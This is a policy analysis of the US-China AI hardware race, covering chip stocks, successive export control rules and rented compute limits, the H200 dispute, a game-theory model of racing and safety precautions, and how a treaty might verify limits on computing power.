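Some evidence supports the argument's main premise. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. But no company has reached that point, and it is doubtful that AI research could already sustain its own acceleration.

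When AI takes over research also matters a great deal. The AI Futures Project expects this to happen in 2027 or 2028, when the United States would still have most of the world's chips and probably enough electricity to run them. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s, because China may have its own chip industry by then and already has an advantage in energy.

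### How much can a small stock do?

More chips also let a country use a finished model more widely. Heim's April 2025 essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares chips to production lines. A company with only a few lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't make many. Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but on Epoch AI's index they were never less than four months behind. The production-line comparison has held up better, since Chinese companies have kept producing strong models with a small fraction of the world's chips. ChinaTalk points out that a company that distils or even steals a model still needs chips to run it for many users.

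However, a country may not need many copies of an AGI. The 4.6 million H100e that Chinese companies had access to in October 2026 could run about 1.6 million copies if each needed 10^15 FLOP/s. The United States could run several times more, but 1.6 million copies doing skilled work around the clock might be enough to design a weapon or run a large intelligence operation.

Bogaart and colleagues recently reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $1,000 covers less than 17 days on one chip, so hardware would hardly limit an attacker. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so someone else had already found the flaws. Finding unknown flaws in a well-defended system is harder and may take a better model or many more attempts.

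A country with more chips could also use them for defense, by searching its own software for flaws before an attacker found them. Its larger stock would then be a real advantage. But companies and users would also have to install every fix on time.

Hardware matters most where each additional copy of a model adds something, as in scientific research or ordinary office work across an economy. An American hardware lead could be very valuable for such work even if Chinese models were just as capable. China's government may be less concerned about having the best model. Chan, an analyst who testified to Congress in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into machines such as robots. Many of those uses need small models, which China's existing chips can run in large numbers.

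## How do export controls and rivalry over hardware affect the race?

American export controls have slowed the growth of China's computing power, but they can't remove the chips it already has. The United States has repeatedly tightened its rules after Chinese buyers found ways around them. In November 2026 it restricted the rental of advanced chips in other countries, and several Chinese AI companies now expect delays to their next models. It is less clear whether the controls make AGI development safer.

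### From chips to rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. They mostly work by requiring a seller to get a licence, which BIS can refuse. The October 2022 rule covered chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, but it was also aimed at China's own factories. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chip companies, described it as limiting the development and production in China of certain chips and of the equipment for making them. Most of the later rules dealt with something that an earlier one had left open:

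| Date | Main change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for AI chips as powerful as the A100 and for advanced chipmaking machines | Buying Nvidia's export versions with slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits that covered those versions, and chips sent to other countries for Chinese companies | Buying the weaker H20 and, in practice, renting chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately | Using memory bought before the deadline |
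| January 2025 | Stricter checks by factories on who designs the advanced chips they make | Several ways for a factory to show that a chip was exempt |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 (a loosening) | Buying H200s, if both governments allowed it |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Renting small amounts abroad, or chips inside the United States |

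The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the site will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. BIS will judge applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt.

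The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Its third target is foreign foundries, the factories that make chips to a customer's design. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they now have fewer ways to show this, depending on where the chip's designer is based. This should make it harder to repeat Huawei's purchase of almost three million dies from TSMC through a shell company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption outside China too, for Israeli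 chip designers that BIS has not already approved.

### How much can a Chinese company still rent?

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit for a data centre is 12 million, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts to 758 H100s or 223 B300s. The B300's TPP is highest at 4-bit precision, so 223 of them amount to only about 500 H100 equivalents.

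In 100 days at 35% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3×10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the estimated pretraining compute of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't get around the limit by spreading a large training run over many small sites. Chinese companies rent roughly one million H100 equivalents abroad, and they would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres to keep all of them below the limit.

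The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore still rent American chips in Texas, although American authorities could cut off that access much more easily.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS now claims that its October 2023 rule already prohibited foreign data centres from buying chips if their main users were Chinese companies. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cover such services, which suggests that it did not already have those powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, according to VOA's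 *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

### New supply and installed chips

Export controls apply to transactions, so no American licence requirement will switch off a chip in a Chinese data centre.

The November rule goes further for chips installed in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner of a foreign data centre needs a licence to start selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even if it bought the chips earlier. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Much of America's power over installed chips therefore comes from its control of new ones, because owners that want to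 replace or expand their hardware have a strong reason to comply.

Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute. Losing all of them would increase the American advantage by a third. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, the formula used earlier converts this to

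ln(4/3) / ln(13) ≈ 0.11 years,

or a little over a month of extra lead. If rented chips make up a third of what China can use for advanced training, the gain is about two months. These are averages for the whole country, and a developer that rents most of its chips could fall much further behind.

### The H200 dispute

The United States has not tightened its rules consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider applications individually instead of refusing them by default. The H200 has more than six times the arithmetic speed of the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could previously buy. It also has 141 gigabytes of a type of HBM that American companies may not sell to China separately.

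McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than its own factories could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000. If each company put all its chips in one data centre, that site would be almost three times the size of the largest operating when McGuire wrote. Meta's Prometheus site had reached 760,000 H100e by May 2026, so the four Chinese sites would have equalled the world's largest only briefly.

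Three million H100e is still a large amount, nearly three times what all Chinese chipmakers will produce in 2026 and more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. McGuire expected Chinese companies to use the chips mainly for training, which could have removed much of the American advantage in training compute.

The sales would also have left American companies with less computing power. Three million H200s need 423 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for almost 1.6 million B300s, or about 3.6 million H100e. As long as memory limits AI chip production and suppliers can use the same production lines for H200s and Blackwell chips, each H200 for China means fewer Blackwell chips for everyone else.

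Very few H200s reached China because its government in effect blocked imports. Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" them, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. China could still let in the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

McGuire thought China's earlier refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. It may have helped, since the United States then offered the H200. But China turned that down too, perhaps to hold out for Blackwell chips. The simpler explanation is that its government wants a guaranteed market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and will accept a chip shortage to create one.

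### Early effects on Chinese developers

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models. CNA reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its plans for new data centres around the world, but said it was still assessing the consequences. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned that the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years, and Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on its own chips. Both companies can also use their stockpiles of Nvidia hardware, and they get priority access to the best Chinese chips.

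Smaller developers have less to fall back on. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, describes delays at two of them:

- Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. It now hopes to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. In the meantime it has released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model a quarter of the size.
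- Moonshot could have to delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027 if it loses all its foreign computing power. It has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and is looking for capacity in Europe and considering training on Chinese chips.

These companies lose money and depend on new models to attract investors, so a long delay could threaten their survival.

The chip rule isn't the only cause of the delays. Z.ai had already missed its schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation of their models. The same defences slowed Moonshot, which has reportedly turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. The reports about both companies come from anonymous sources, and any developer whose model is late has a reason to blame the US government.

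The rule had been in force for only about two weeks when these reports appeared, so it is too early to measure its effect on the models. The evidence that it has changed the chip market is stronger. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Chinese technology shares fell 13% in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*.

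### Do controls preserve a lead or help Huawei?

McGuire argues that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage, because China equals or surpasses it in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. If so, selling China advanced chips would give away the one advantage keeping American companies ahead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that lead might be worth keeping because democracies are more likely to develop AI safely, while authoritarian governments tend to suppress dissent and hide failures, which makes serious accidents more likely. They want to influence who leads and do not call for faster AI development overall.

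Export controls have clearly preserved a large US lead in hardware. Huawei will produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of advanced machines and memory. The US lead in AI models has been much smaller, at about half a year, though it would presumably be even smaller if Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted.

Critics reply that the controls create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. When the United States tightened them in October 2023, one Chinese analyst predicted that they would be "a huge gift" to Huawei, according to Semafor's *US chip curbs hamper China's AI plans*. Nvidia had over 90% of the Chinese market at the time. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He has also argued that they push Chinese developers towards Chinese hardware and software.

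Market share data support the critics. By 2025 Nvidia supplied only about 55% of the AI chips shipped in China, and Huawei's share had doubled in two years to a fifth. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Chinese companies are also spending more. Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60% in the quarter to September, although analysts McGuire cited had expected spending by China's large cloud companies to stagnate.

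Export controls give Chinese chipmakers a larger share of their home market, but they leave China with less computing power than unrestricted imports would. Chinese customers are willing to buy far more chips than Huawei can make, so extra demand does little to increase its output in the short run. Controls on finished chips encourage China's chip industry to grow, but it can't easily do so with limited access to chipmaking machines and memory. The Chinese government's refusal of the H200 suggests that it would support domestic suppliers even if the United States lifted its controls.

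The cost to American companies has been modest so far. Nvidia used to earn 20–25% of its revenue in China, but it can now sell almost all its output in other countries. The loss would matter more if supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese companies began to export competitive systems. A Chinese developer that has spent years adapting its software to Huawei's chips may also have little reason to return to Nvidia. The controls therefore look most useful if AGI arrives within a few years, while China still can't make enough chips, and the critics' argument becomes much stronger if AGI takes until the late 2030s.

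Controls also give each government something to bargain with. In September 2025 the United States expanded its restrictions to cover companies owned by firms on its blacklist, then suspended the expansion for a year during a trade truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. China has promised "necessary measures" in response to the November rule, and it could use its dominance in rare earths, which manufacturers of many high-technology products need, as leverage.

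### How a small lead affects safety

A country or company that fears losing a race may skip tests that would slow it down. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus precaution wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of precaution. If the AI is unsafe, it causes a disaster that harms everyone equally.

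A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the follower can still win by taking slightly fewer than *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It will accept defeat only if

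*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader therefore takes precautions of Δ / *e* or 1, whichever is lower. Greater precautions would tempt the follower to cut its own and overtake.

To see what this means in practice, suppose that taking every precaution would delay a project by 12 months:

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |
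| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6.5 months | 46% | 0% |
| 13 months | 0% | 0% |

The percentages depend entirely on the invented 12-month delay, but they show that a longer lead and less hostility can each make a race safer. The follower's willingness to take the risk is enough to make the leader cut precautions, even though the follower doesn't overtake in this example.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that teams can behave less safely when they know more about each other's progress. But their model is very simple. It has a single winner and assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Real developers can lose customers by releasing unreliable AI, and some safety research also makes AI more useful.

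If the model is roughly right, it offers some support for export controls, since a longer American lead would leave more time for precautions. But an American developer's closest rivals are usually other American developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used similar amounts of computing power at the end of 2025, and a 13-month lead over China wouldn't help a company that was only a month ahead of an American competitor. The controls may also increase enmity between the two governments, which would cancel some of the benefit.

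Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for using a lead to slow down in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the model, this means using Δ for precautions instead of trying to increase it. It would work only if the leading American companies slowed down together, through an agreement or regulation. If they paused for longer than their lead, Chinese developers would catch up. But if they kept their advantage in chips during the pause, they might regain much of the lead afterwards.

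### Would a trailing country attack Taiwan?

A country that expects to lose the race could cut precautions or, worse, attack its rivals' projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one country decisive power, perhaps with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Taiwan's chip factories are another possible target, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there, within range of Chinese missiles.

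By barring Chinese companies from making advanced AI chips at TSMC, American controls may make TSMC's factories less valuable to China. This could weaken one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. China would still have other reasons to avoid a war, which would risk enormous casualties and economic damage. Its electronics industry also needs Taiwanese chips for products that the controls don't cover.

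An attack would also do little to change the balance quickly. If all production outside China had stopped at the end of September 2026, when the world had perhaps 40 to 45 million H100e, China would have had about 3.6 million at home and other countries about 39 million. Even if its annual output of 1.1 million doubled every year, China would need a little over four years to catch up.

China's incentive to destroy the chip factories therefore depends on whether existing hardware is enough for AGI. If it is, destroying them wouldn't stop American companies from developing AGI, and a desperate government would have more reason to steal a model or sabotage a data centre. If AGI needs many times more chips than the world has now, stopping new supply would protect China from losing the race. That would make the factories a more tempting target and give the United States more reason to build replacements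 elsewhere.

### Could a treaty limit computing power?

Governments could instead agree to limit the race. Most proposals focus on computing power because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could compare production records from TSMC and the three main memory makers with the chips that each country declares. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, and electricity use provides another check.

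The November rule already requires some of the necessary records. To show that it didn't know about Chinese users, a chip seller must be able to provide information about its customer's customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, Mint reports. But an American agency acting alone is very different from an international inspectorate, and China would be very unlikely to accept a system that leaves out data centres in the United States.

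*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips are being used for, which counting them doesn't show. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the parameters they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings used. Inspectors could then repeat short sections of the training and see whether they got the same results. They would need to inspect only a sample of the chips to detect a large illegal training run, provided they knew where all the chips were.

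MIRI proposed much stricter limits in 2025. Its draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, restrict some kinds of AI research, and require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s at 35% utilisation would need almost six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored group of chips could not easily break the cap on its own.

The existing stock of chips makes any such agreement harder to enforce than it would have been a few years ago. A limit on new production would leave every country with the chips it already had, and those might be enough to build a dangerous system. Inspectors might also miss some of them, since the high end of the estimate for chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low end. If a government secretly assembled 1% of the world's current stock, about 400,000 H100e, it could perform 1.2×10^27 FLOP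 in 100 days, more than twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

A country could also leave the agreement openly. If China used all 3.6 million H100e on its territory together, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in less than five days. The same run would take about 200 days on Huawei's Horinger site alone. A treaty that kept chips in separate groups with slow connections between them would therefore give other governments much more time to respond.

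Better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed cap. The table shows how long it would take for a capability that first needed 5×10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4, to fit under a cap of 10^24:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Time until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years |
| 20× | 2.1 years |

Progress would probably be slower under a treaty, since researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from. Governments could lower the cap each year, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and published estimates range from threefold to 20-fold. A lower cap would also affect more ordinary users of AI chips and require inspectors to monitor smaller sites. MIRI includes restrictions on research for this reason, but these are much harder to verify than a count of chips.
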